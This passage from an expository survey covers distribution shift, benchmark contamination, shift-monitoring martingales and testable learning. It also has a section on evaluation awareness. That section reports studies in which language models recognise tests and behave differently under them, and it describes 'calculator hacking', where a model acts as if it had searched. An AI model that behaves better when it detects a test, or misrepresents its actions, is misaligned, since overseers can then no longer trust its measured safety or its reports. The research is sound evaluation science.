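| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION-200M | 200 million | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION-200M after the 2023 removal of near-copies | 187 million | 6.4% | 11.8% |

Even the minimum for LAION-200M is about 16 million renditions, 12 times the number of images in all of ImageNet. The 2023 clean-up had left most of these renditions in place.

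Mayilvahanan and colleagues then built a set of 57 million natural images and trained CLIP on it from scratch. For comparison, they trained it on a random sample of LAION-200M of the same size, and on sets in which renditions replaced some of the natural images. They also cleaned the tests, several of which contained at least 5% of images in the wrong style. The accuracies on the cleaned tests were:

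| Training set of 57 million images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |

CLIP trained without renditions scored 21.8 points lower on renditions than CLIP trained on the random sample, a loss of more than half its accuracy. It was slightly better on natural images, so it was not a worse model in general. The relative loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images.

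The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, which could account for some of the difference. The sets with replacements give a cleaner comparison. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled the accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a point.

CLIP did learn something about drawings from natural images. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance with so many possible classes, and models that started with more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The original CLIP's score is still useful to someone who wants to sort drawings, but it is poor evidence of how CLIP would handle a style missing from its training data.

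The study covered one CLIP design and one distinction between styles. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same result for larger collections and other designs, because earlier research had traced CLIP's robustness mainly to its training data. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (Son, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used less computation by making a finished CLIP model "forget" a collection of images in several styles, instead of retraining a model from scratch. The model's accuracy on sketches was 45.5%, compared with 57.2% for a model that had the same extra training without the forgetting. Its accuracy on ImageNet was also lower, at 48.8% compared with 52.0%, so the procedure had done some general damage. This supports the finding about style, but more weakly than the retraining experiment does.

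### Detecting copied questions

The same problem arises when language models are tested on exam questions, programming puzzles and other published tests. Their training data may contain a question word for word, a close paraphrase, or a web page that discusses the solution. The usual argument for held-out tests then fails, because using a different test question might have meant different training data, and therefore a different model.

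The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data, but most leading developers do not release theirs, so outsiders have to infer contamination from the model's answers. They can reword questions or change their details and see whether the model's score drops. A drop suggests that the model had memorised the originals, though the new versions may be harder.

Evaluators can also use dates to check whether a test is new to a model. A model's training data end at a cutoff, so questions written later cannot be in them. If a model solves 60% of the questions from before its cutoff and 45% of those from after it, memorisation may explain the difference. This inference assumes that the older and newer questions are otherwise equally difficult. Several benchmarks have reported such drops, including LiveCodeBench, a collection of dated programming problems.

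In *Test of Time*, published at the language-processing conference ACL in 2026, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025) showed that the fall depends heavily on how the questions are written. They collected mathematics and physics papers that had appeared online over 26 months, and had OpenAI's o4-mini model write 1,643 multi-step problems based on theorems in them. The eight models tested were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate on problems from papers that appeared after their cutoffs than on problems from earlier papers, although developers commonly include papers like these in training data.

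The researchers then blanked out terms in the papers' abstracts and had models fill them in. This time, accuracy usually fell after the cutoff. It fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three models on papers from an earlier benchmark, but by only 0.7 to 2.3 points for three models on 400 of the newly collected papers. Each model in the second group filled in five blanks per paper, or about 2,000 in total, and chance could easily produce differences that small with that many answers.

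Rewording had a more striking effect on LiveCodeBench. After o4-mini reworded 400 of its problems without changing their solutions, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer did clearly worse on the later ones. The effect on questions about news events was mixed. For GPT-4o-mini, the fall after the cutoff shrank from 7.6 to 5.0 points, and for GPT-4 a fall of 1.0 became a rise of 2.8. A fall on news questions is also hard to interpret, because a model that has never seen a test can still do worse on events that happened after its training.

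To examine the mechanism, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 papers from the public training data of the model OLMo 2. For each question, they estimated which of 10,000 training documents had most influenced OLMo 2's answer. The source paper ranked first for 31 of the 40 fill-in-the-blank questions, but for only 7 of the 40 problems that a model had written. A question that repeats its source's wording seems to trigger recall that a rewritten question does not.

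A steady score across the cutoff is therefore weak evidence that a test is clean, as Zhang and colleagues stress. This applies to *InteractBench* (2026), a programming benchmark on which six recent models showed no sudden drop. *InteractBench* averaged accuracy over all problems released in or after a given year, then moved that year forward. Such averages can also hide a sudden drop. Suppose a model solves 80% of the problems from each of the years 2021 to 2023, and 40% of those from 2024 and 2025. With equal numbers of problems per year, the averages for starting years 2021 to 2025 are 64%, 60%, 53%, 40% and 40%, which looks like a gradual decline.

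### Fresh and private questions

Testers can avoid much of this investigation by using questions that the model cannot have seen. Developers of "live" benchmarks keep collecting new questions. *Proof of Time* (2026) checks models' judgements of research ideas against citations, awards and other outcomes that became known only after the cutoff.

Questions that are new to one model may be in the next model's training data. Scores from different months also come from different questions, so a higher score may only mean that the questions were easier. To compare two models fairly, a tester needs to give both the same questions, all written after both models' training cutoffs.

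Some developers keep their tests private instead. This can preserve a test for longer, but outsiders cannot check whether the questions are good or whether any have leaked.

Neither approach prevents new test items from resembling the training data in style. A programming problem from last week's contest is new, but it resembles thousands of older contest problems. If a model solves it, that is good evidence that the model can solve other contest problems, but much weaker evidence that it can maintain a company's old software.

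### How often models recognise a test

A test can also give misleading results because it looks like a test. A language model's answer depends on the text it receives, so if test questions contain recognisable signs of a test that real requests lack, the model may have learned to respond differently to the two. Researchers call a model's ability to tell tests from real requests "evaluation awareness".

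*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use. Each model was asked up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from a live product. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

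Small differences between these scores mean little, because the method affects them. All the models tended to judge conversations written by Claude models to be real use. The identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. A set of questions that worked well for one model could also lower another's AUROC by up to 0.08.

OpenAI found a much sharper separation with its own traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had GPT-5.2 produce the conversations, then had separate copies of it classify them as tests or real use. They also used a monitor to check whether the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend:

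| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
| Tests for scheming against developers | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, public programming tasks | 100% | 0% |
| AIME, public mathematics problems | 99.9% | 0% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA, private questions | 98.9% | 0% |
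| MonorepoBench, private programming tasks | 99.5% | 0% |

Test questions that had been kept secret were still recognizable as test questions. GPT-5.2 identified them mostly from obvious signs, such as exam-style wording or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Many of the real requests it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

A yes-or-no detector with these rates has an AUROC of about 0.97, while Li and colleagues measured at most 0.83 for OpenAI's models. The two teams used different tests and different real conversations, so neither figure is a fixed property of a model. Both figures also measure how well a model can spot a test when asked to, and it may not look for one unprompted.

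Models' unprompted statements give much lower figures, as the last column of the table shows. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared such statements with the internal activity of six open models. In every model, a simple measure of that activity separated test prompts from real ones with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness of being tested. The internal measure also barely predicted which answers would mention a test. The test prompts and real prompts differed in topic, style and length, so part of the internal signal may reflect those differences.

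### Whether recognition changes behaviour

If a model can tell a test from real use, the measurement is distorted only if the model behaves differently in the two. The best evidence that models sometimes do so comes from experiments that alter a model's internal activity. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation organisation Apollo Research describes one such experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features connected with fake or suspicious content, the model misbehaved more and was less likely to mention that it was being tested.

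In *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3*, researchers at Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that newer open models mention tests more often, which makes them look safer than they are. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks in a model's reasoning changed how often it acted covertly. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) conclude that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

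Stated awareness has also become more common in some models. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a review, reports that Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 10% to 15% of behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported a significantly higher rate for Claude Sonnet 5 than for its predecessors. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

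There are good reasons to doubt that the effect is large everywhere. Suppressing an internal feature may change more than whether the model treats a scenario as a test, so the resulting misbehaviour could have another cause. The effects also differ in size and direction between models. A model may behave well because it treats the scenario as a test, or badly because it treats nothing in the scenario as real. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that the open model Qwen3-32B was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply with a request when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability rather than of safety. This is a correlation, but it suggests that a single "awareness" score combines opposite tendencies.

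In many tests, models hardly ever mention being tested. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most open models almost never did so, even in scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate for frontier models. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found a rate below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. That study compared hints from a user with hints from a software tool, and the difference between them remained after the researchers excluded the flagged cases.

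A model that rarely mentions being tested is reassuring only for some purposes. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test cases and mentions the test in another 5%. If it would have misbehaved in all of that 5% had it not recognised the test, its real rate of misbehaviour would be 6%. An error of five percentage points matters little for a mathematics score, but here the real rate would be six times the measured rate. Models may also react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and counting mentions cannot detect that.

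The evidence is good enough to say that recognition has distorted some alignment tests of some models. It does not establish how large the distortion typically is, and a near-perfect detection rate like GPT-5.2's does not measure this.

### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI's alternative removes most of the signs of a test. Williams and colleagues take real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and another model grades it for various kinds of misbehaviour. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of its own simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4% of real ones.

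The researchers used this method to forecast how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 types of misbehaviour, and fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates. They also applied it retrospectively to earlier releases. In 13 comparable cases where a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, while OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts, did so in 7.

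This result does not show that the simulation did better because it hid the signs of a test. The difficult prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because earlier models had responded badly to them. The main reason may be that the simulation used a representative sample of conversations.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation was also no more accurate on average than a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model, though it was closer for 11 of the 20 types of misbehaviour. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

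Most of the largest errors arose because the simulated software environment differed from the real one. With a perfect copy of that environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Copying it is hardest when a model works with tools, since its next step may depend on files and websites that have changed. In a trial with programming tasks, OpenAI gave a second model the original conversation, the code as it had been at the time and other records, and had it imitate the tools' responses. A GPT-5.4 judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, where 50% would mean that it could not tell them apart. When the second model did not have those records, the judge did so 11.6% of the time.

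Tests of this kind still assume that future requests will resemble past ones, but next month's users may ask for different things, partly in response to the new model. The ChatGPT sample also left out business customers and conversations with attached files, so its forecasts apply best to the kinds of conversations it included.

Outsiders seldom have access to recent private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The forecasts for three recent OpenAI models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For six types of misbehaviour connected with tools and longer tasks, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the other types. Most WildChat conversations are short and involve no such work.

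A small sample can also miss rare failures. With 100,000 conversations, a tester has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a failure that occurs three times in 100,000, but only a 1% chance if the failure occurs once in ten million. OpenAI therefore still recommends purpose-built tests for rare but severe risks, although these may contain obvious signs that they are tests.

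## Checking assumptions against data

A hospital can compare its patients' measurements with those in a model's training data on the day it starts using the model. Outcomes arrive later, often one patient at a time, and allow stronger checks.

### Comparing old and new inputs

A two-sample test measures how often two samples from the same distribution would differ by chance at least as much as the observed samples do. For a single measurement, such as age, comparing averages or proportions may be enough. With hundreds of measurements, an analyst who checks them one at a time can miss a change in how they relate to one another. A common alternative is to train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. In *Classification of Stress via Ambulatory ECG and GSR Data* (2022), a study of heart and skin signals, the researchers labelled every training case 1 and every test case 0, shuffled them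 together, trained classifiers on 80% of the mixture and used them to classify the remaining 20%.

Suppose the mixture contains 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases. If the two groups don't differ, a classifier should sort about 200 of the 400 held-out cases correctly. If it gets 240 right, the distributions almost certainly differ, because chance would produce a score that high less than one time in a thousand. A score near 200 is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, since a better classifier might have found a difference.

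A change in the data may barely affect a model's error, even when we are certain it occurred. The earlier model was wrong for 5% of young patients and 20% of old ones. If the share of old patients rises from 20% to 20.3%, comparing two samples of a million patients will almost certainly detect the change, but the model's error rate will rise by less than 0.05 percentage points.

Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, give three examples with a sepsis model that uses only the patient's age:

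| Change | Do the ages change? | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| More young adults, who were common in training and are easier to predict | Yes | Harmless |
| Patients much older than those in training | Yes | Harmful |
| A new microbe that is especially severe in children | No | Harmful |

A test on ages alone would raise an alarm in the first two cases and miss the third.

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (2022) presents a test that targets harm more directly. The researchers train extra classifiers to agree with the deployed model on the training data but disagree with it on the new cases. If these classifiers disagree with the model much more often on new cases than on familiar ones, the training data don't determine how to classify the new cases, so the model's predictions for them are doubtful. This test outperformed earlier ones, particularly with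 as few as ten new cases, but it would still miss the new microbe.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

A hospital may want to estimate the model's accuracy rather than receive an alarm. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to do this using the model's confidence. Suppose the model gets 920 of 1,000 held-out cases right. The tester finds the confidence level that 920 of those cases exceed. If only 850 of 1,000 new cases exceed that level, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

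On several image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They are reliable only if the share of confident cases continues to match the share of correct ones. The new microbe would lower the model's accuracy without changing its confidence, so the estimate would stay the same.

Other methods make different assumptions. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) reviews several and adds one for cases where the outcome proportions and a few inputs change together.

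| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Importance weighting | The chance of each outcome given the inputs has not changed |
| Label-shift correction | The inputs typical of each outcome have not changed |
| Confidence threshold | The share of confident cases still matches the share of correct ones |
| Trend fitted to other labelled domains | Accuracy falls with distance from the training data in the new domain as it did in the others |
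| Pairing new cases with similar old ones | Each new case has the outcome of the old case it is paired with |
| Joint-shift estimation | Only the outcome proportions and a few inputs have changed |

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can do without such an assumption. Someone who knew the training distribution and the new input distribution exactly still could not work out an arbitrary model's accuracy unless the assumption also fixed the probability of each outcome given the new inputs. In the earlier screening example, where alarms rose to 34%, the test's error would be 10% under label shift but about 18% under covariate shift.

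### Betting against exchangeability

If the hospital runs a two-sample test every week, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, and the tests are independent, it has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. A test martingale limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period. It measures the evidence by the capital of an imaginary gambler who bets against exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases carries no information.

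1. The monitor gives each case a strangeness score, such as the gap between the model's prediction and the outcome.
2. It calculates the share *p* of all cases so far, including the newest, that are at least as strange as the newest one. Under exchangeability, with ties broken at random, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely.
3. The gambler chooses a bet before seeing *p*. In one simple bet, the capital is multiplied by 1.5 − *p*, so it grows by 40% if *p* is 0.1 and shrinks by 40% if *p* is 0.9.

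Under exchangeability, the average multiplier is 1, so the game is fair. The gambler then has at most a one in a thousand chance of ever multiplying the initial stake a thousandfold, however long the monitor runs. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at that point and expect to finish with more than the initial stake, which is impossible in a fair game. This bound is Ville's inequality. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes monitors that raise the alarm at a thousandfold gain.

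The gambler's money can grow quickly after a real change. If every new case is stranger than at least half of a large pool of earlier ones, the simple bet typically multiplies the money by a thousand after about 32 cases.

However, strange cases also join the pool and make later ones look less strange. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on a method that avoids this by ranking each new case against a fixed reference set. That set is only a sample, so its ranks are slightly off even without a shift, and a gambler betting on a shift could profit from the error. The method therefore reduces the payoff of every bet. With 1,000 reference cases and 95% confidence, one standard version of this reduction makes betting profitable only if the average rank is off by more than 4.3 percentage points, the same margin as for a held-out test of that size.

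If the shift comes late, a gambler who has been betting from the start has lost capital and has to win it back. Liu and colleagues divide the stake among many gamblers, each of whom holds cash until a different starting time, so the one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. On artificial data and damaged photographs, when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 cases, this method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales. They also prove that some extra delay is unavoidable when the shift comes late, but with their method the delay grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases before the shift. The monitor can run on scores calculated from inputs alone, but then, like a two-sample test on inputs, it can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of inputs the same.

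Prinster and colleagues also use outcomes, and their monitor tolerates mild covariate shift by applying importance weights when it ranks each new case. The gambler can therefore expect to profit only if the weights are wrong or the chance of an outcome given the inputs has changed. A second martingale tracks only the inputs. If both raise an alarm, the likely cause is a covariate shift too extreme for the weights to correct. If only the main martingale does, conditional shift is more likely, though the inputs may also have changed in a way the second martingale did not detect.

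One test used American medical spending data with a harmless shift introduced after the 500th of 3,000 cases. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. In a test on images, the weighted martingale raised no alarm for mild or moderate changes in brightness but did for the most severe.

On three data sets with conditional shift, the weighted martingale needed 116 to 190 cases on average to raise an alarm. A method from *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), which tracks the model's errors directly, needed 537 to 803 on average. Both methods have to wait for the outcome of each case.

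The first four versions of *WATCH* also left an assumption out of their main theorem. The theorem requires that, once the values of the earlier cases are known, their order does not affect the next case. A later version gives a counterexample with three observations and adds the missing condition. This condition holds in the setting of the experiments, so their results remain valid.

### Alarms on real streams

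Many real data streams are not exchangeable even when nothing is wrong. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a test martingale to control a program that corrected forecasts for five data sets, including weather, traffic and electricity use. They fixed the design in advance and ran every combination of the data sets with three forecasting models, three versions of the control system and three random seeds, 135 runs in all. The alarm threshold was a twentyfold gain in the martingale. If the scores had been exchangeable, at most about seven runs would have been expected to reach it, but all 135 did.

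Two control experiments help explain this. On artificial exchangeable scores, the same code raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs, so the code alone was not responsible. The researchers then ran the complete system on artificial data without drift, and it raised an alarm in all 60 runs. Some part of the system's own adaptation had broken exchangeability, but the experiment does not show which.

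The alarms increased the error because each one made the program adapt more aggressively. On the weather data, a brief period of large errors set off repeated alarms. The program's response raised the peak error of one forecasting model to about 12 times its level without the monitor, and with the other two models the error grew so large that the run had to stop. Most of the system's benefit came from a simpler component that limited the influence of isolated strange observations and needed no guarantee about false alarms.

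Han and Qu studied only one control system, and a different response to the alarms might have been harmless. But an alarm about exchangeability is unsurprising in weather data, because each day's temperature resembles the previous day's. Han and Qu recommend that anyone who reports a guarantee that assumes exchangeability also report how often the monitor raises an alarm on clean data and on artificial data that satisfy the assumption.

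For dependent data, the gambler can bet against the model's own probabilities instead. Suppose a model repeatedly gives an event a 10% chance, and the gambler suspects 20%. A suitable bet doubles the capital if the event happens and loses a ninth of it otherwise. The bet is fair if the model is right, because 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. If the true chance is 20%, the capital typically grows a thousandfold in about 155 cases. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) develops such monitors for models that predict how a system moves from one state to the next. They do not assume exchangeability or an unchanging distribution, but they need data on what happens next.

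### Learning algorithms with a built-in check

Some learning algorithms are fast only if the inputs have a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian (the bell curve extended to many variables). Checking the whole distribution first can take far more work than the learning itself. For 100 yes-or-no inputs, testing whether all combinations are equally likely takes on the order of 2⁵⁰ cases, or about a quadrillion.

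Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed checking only what the algorithm needs. Let opt be the lowest error of any rule in the chosen class, ε the extra error the user will tolerate and δ a small chance of failure. The algorithm receives labelled cases and either rejects them or returns a rule *h*. It must satisfy two conditions:

- Whatever the distribution, P(the algorithm accepts and error(*h*) > opt + ε) ≤ δ.
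- If the inputs have the assumed distribution, P(the algorithm accepts) ≥ 1 − δ.

Without the second condition, an algorithm could satisfy the first by rejecting all data. The algorithm may accept data that violate the assumption, as long as the rule it returns is still good.

A held-out test cannot replace this check, because it measures error(*h*) but not opt. If a rule misclassifies 20% of the held-out cases, the labels may be too noisy for any rule to do better, or the algorithm may have failed to find a rule that misclassifies only 5%.

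Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's main example is the class of halfspaces, which, like Hand's linear rule, compare a weighted sum of the inputs with a threshold. Their algorithm compares the data's moments, which are averages of products of inputs, with their values under the assumed distribution. If the inputs are yes-or-no, coded as +1 and −1, and all combinations are equally likely, every product of different inputs should average about 0. The algorithm checks all products of up to *k* inputs.

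The check can miss some differences. Suppose the third of three inputs always equals the product of the first two. Each input averages 0 and so does the product of any two, so a check with *k* = 2 would accept the data, although only four of the eight possible combinations occur. A check with *k* = 3 would reject the data, because the product of all three inputs is always 1.

Such gaps are tolerable if *k* is large enough. A polynomial, which is a weighted sum of products of inputs, can approximate a halfspace. The polynomial's average depends only on the averages of those products. If those averages closely match the assumed values, the approximation that makes fast learning possible also works on the actual data.

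With 100 inputs and *k* = 4, there are about 4.1 million averages to check, which is manageable compared with a quadrillion cases. But *k* must grow as ε shrinks. The running time in the original paper is roughly the number of inputs to the power 1/ε⁴, so with ε at 10% the exponent is about 10,000, before constants and logarithmic factors. Later work reduced the exponent to 1/ε², or about 100. These results show how the running time grows with the number of inputs and are far from usable software.

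For some classes, learning with a built-in check takes much longer than learning without one. One example is monotone rules, in which changing an input from no to yes never changes the answer from yes to no. If the distribution is known to be uniform, learning monotone rules with *n* inputs takes time that grows roughly like 2 to the power √*n*, but any algorithm with a built-in check needs time exponential in *n*.

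### Extending the check to new data

Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's guarantee applies to new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, extend the idea to deployment data that may differ in any way. Their algorithm receives labelled cases with input distribution D and unlabelled inputs from a deployment distribution D′. In the simplest version, one rule *f* from the class determines the outcomes in both settings. The conditions are:

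- With probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts and returns *h*, then P(*h*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x*)) ≤ ε for inputs *x* from D′.
- If D′ = D, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

One version of the algorithm works as follows:

1. Estimate the averages of all products of up to *k* inputs in the deployment data.
2. Reject if any of them is not close to its value under D.
3. Otherwise, fit the best polynomial of degree *k* to the training data, and predict "yes" where it is positive and "no" where it is negative.

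The divergence in Ben-David's bound could serve the same purpose as the first two steps, but all known algorithms for computing it take exponential time, even for halfspaces. With *d* inputs, the moment check's running time is about *d* raised to a power proportional to *k*, which is much less when a small *k* is enough.

When no single rule fits both settings perfectly, the guarantee weakens to a constant multiple of λ, plus ε, where λ is the combined error of the best joint rule in Ben-David's bound. λ depends on deployment outcomes that the algorithm doesn't see, and Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If the link between appearance and taste reversed completely in the earlier mango example, the inputs would still match and the algorithm would have to accept the data. Any rule's errors in the two settings would add up to 100%, so λ would be 100% and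 the guarantee would be useless.

The original definition also lets an algorithm reject every shift, including harmless ones. In *Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2024) developed algorithms that must accept a wide range of harmless shifts. For some classes, the check tests only whether too many new inputs lie near the boundary between "yes" and "no", where a small error in the fitted rule matters most. They also separated training from checking, so a company could train a model and a hospital with much less computing power could check it against its own inputs. In some settings, they reduced the error guarantee from a multiple of λ to nearly λ.

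### Checking noise, and checking the checker

A learning algorithm may also assume that label errors follow Massart noise, meaning that each label's chance of being wrong can vary from case to case but never exceeds a limit below one half. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithm that checks this assumption together with the Gaussian one for all halfspaces. After fitting a rule, the algorithm cuts the input space into thin stripes parallel to the rule's boundary and checks that each stripe contains the expected share of cases and that the moments within it look Gaussian. It also looks for regions where labels differ from the rule's predictions more often than the noise limit allows, which would suggest that another halfspace fits better. The running time grows faster than any fixed power of the number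 of inputs as ε shrinks, but there is evidence that this is necessary even without the checks.

Programs that test assumptions also rely on assumptions. A halfspace tester, for instance, checks whether any linear rule could fit the data well, so that a developer can avoid training the wrong type of model. The most efficient testers assume a particular input distribution and may give wrong answers under any other. In *Testable Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026), a tester can abstain as well as accept or reject. With high probability, any answer it gives must be correct under every distribution, and it may abstain only if its assumption is false.

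The number of extra queries this protection requires depends on the type of rule. For rules that require several yes-or-no conditions to hold at once, a tester that may abstain needs about as many queries as one that relies on its assumption without checking it, and that number does not grow with the number of inputs. For monotone rules, the tester that may abstain needs exponentially more queries.

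Halfspaces fall in between. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) call the third answer "Tantrum" in a companion paper, *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing*. With *n* inputs, their tester needs about *n*^(2/3) queries, compared with about *n* for a tester that makes no assumption. For a million inputs, that is 10,000 instead of a million, ignoring constants. They also found that an older result depends on its assumption holding exactly. If the data are exactly Gaussian with equal spread in every direction, about √*n* random labelled cases are enough, or 1,000 for a million inputs, but if the spread may differ between directions by even a tiny fixed percentage, at least about 10,000 are needed.

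### Changed customers or a broken pipeline

Once a check finds a change in the inputs, someone has to find the cause. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, use the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If recorded listening falls, subscribers may be listening less, which makes them more likely to leave. Alternatively, the software that combines two tables may have failed and filled in zeros, in which case subscribers' behaviour has not changed.

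The researchers simulated both problems and estimated the model's F1 score without outcomes. F1 combines the share of flagged subscribers who really leave with the share of leavers whom the model flags, and runs from 0 to 1. The average errors were:

| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Importance weighting | Pairing with old cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
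| Failed table join | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both changes occurred at once, the methods did worse than assuming no change.

Leest and colleagues reproduce changes in the current data on old records with known outcomes. Suppose a fault has left the age field empty for 60% of current customers. They delete ages from the old records at the same rate and fill the gaps as the live system does. Then they reweight the old records to match the current customers, using only fields that the fault did not affect. The model's score on these altered records estimates its current performance. To estimate the benefit of repairing the fault, they repeat the test without deleting the ages and compare the scores.

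They tested this on 15 real data sets in which the population differed between the old and new data, and added simulated faults. For missing values, the average errors in F1, multiplied by 100, were:

| Method | 12 benchmark data sets | Streaming subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume F1 is unchanged | 4.81 | 11.21 | 2.90 |
| Importance weighting | 3.99 | 9.87 | 3.45 |
| Pairing with old cases | 12.22 | 15.71 | 4.22 |
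| Reproduce both changes | 2.63 | 6.84 | 3.39 |

Reproducing both changes usually worked best, but not for the F1 score on loan defaults. Accounting for the new population also improved the average estimate of a repair's benefit for every combination of dataset, fault type and measure.

A simulated 12-week deployment for the streaming service shows that the size of a fault is a poor guide to its importance. In week 6, a table join failed for a substantial share of customers, but repairing it would have helped little. Correcting the payment method codes would have helped most. In week 12, restoring out-of-date listening records would have lowered F1.

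These results come from favourable conditions, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and mostly assumed that engineers had identified them correctly. In a separate test with four faults at once, the estimates became less accurate as fewer faults were identified. In week 8 of the simulated deployment, the method missed a sharp fall in performance that was already in the original data. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled from the week before. The cause is unknown, but the reweighting would miss any change in how likely otherwise similar customers were to leave.

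### What fresh outcomes settle

A random sample of recent outcomes would show a fall in accuracy whatever its cause. Suppose a hospital doesn't know whether its model still misjudges 8% of patients or now misjudges 20%. It checks 100 randomly chosen patients and concludes that the error rate has risen if the model is wrong about at least 14, and that it hasn't otherwise. Whichever rate is true, the hospital will reach the wrong conclusion less than 5% of the time. If the patients' measurements look the same in both cases, the hospital couldn't use unlabelled records to distinguish them, however many it had.

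Detecting small changes takes far more labels, as the earlier experiment with controlled shifts showed. The labels may also arrive late, as with the streaming service, which has to wait 37 days to learn who left.

An acceptable average can also hide failures on one type of case. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study systems that list possible outcomes for each case. For each outcome, the list must include it in at least, say, 90% of the cases where it is the right one. A system can always meet this target by listing every outcome, but such a list is useless. They prove that two situations can have identical training data and identical new inputs but require lists of different lengths. Without outcomes from the new data, any system that meets the target in both situations must produce unnecessarily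 long lists in one of them.

The proposed remedy is to collect labelled cases for each outcome. For a 90% target and 95% confidence, the formula gives a minimum of 42 cases per outcome when there are two possible outcomes, and 74 when there are 60. If an outcome has fewer cases than the minimum, the system has to include it in every list. Finding enough cases can be expensive. If a disease affects 1% of patients, a hospital would have to test about 4,200 randomly chosen patients to find 42 who have it.

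## Replacing an assumption with a weaker one

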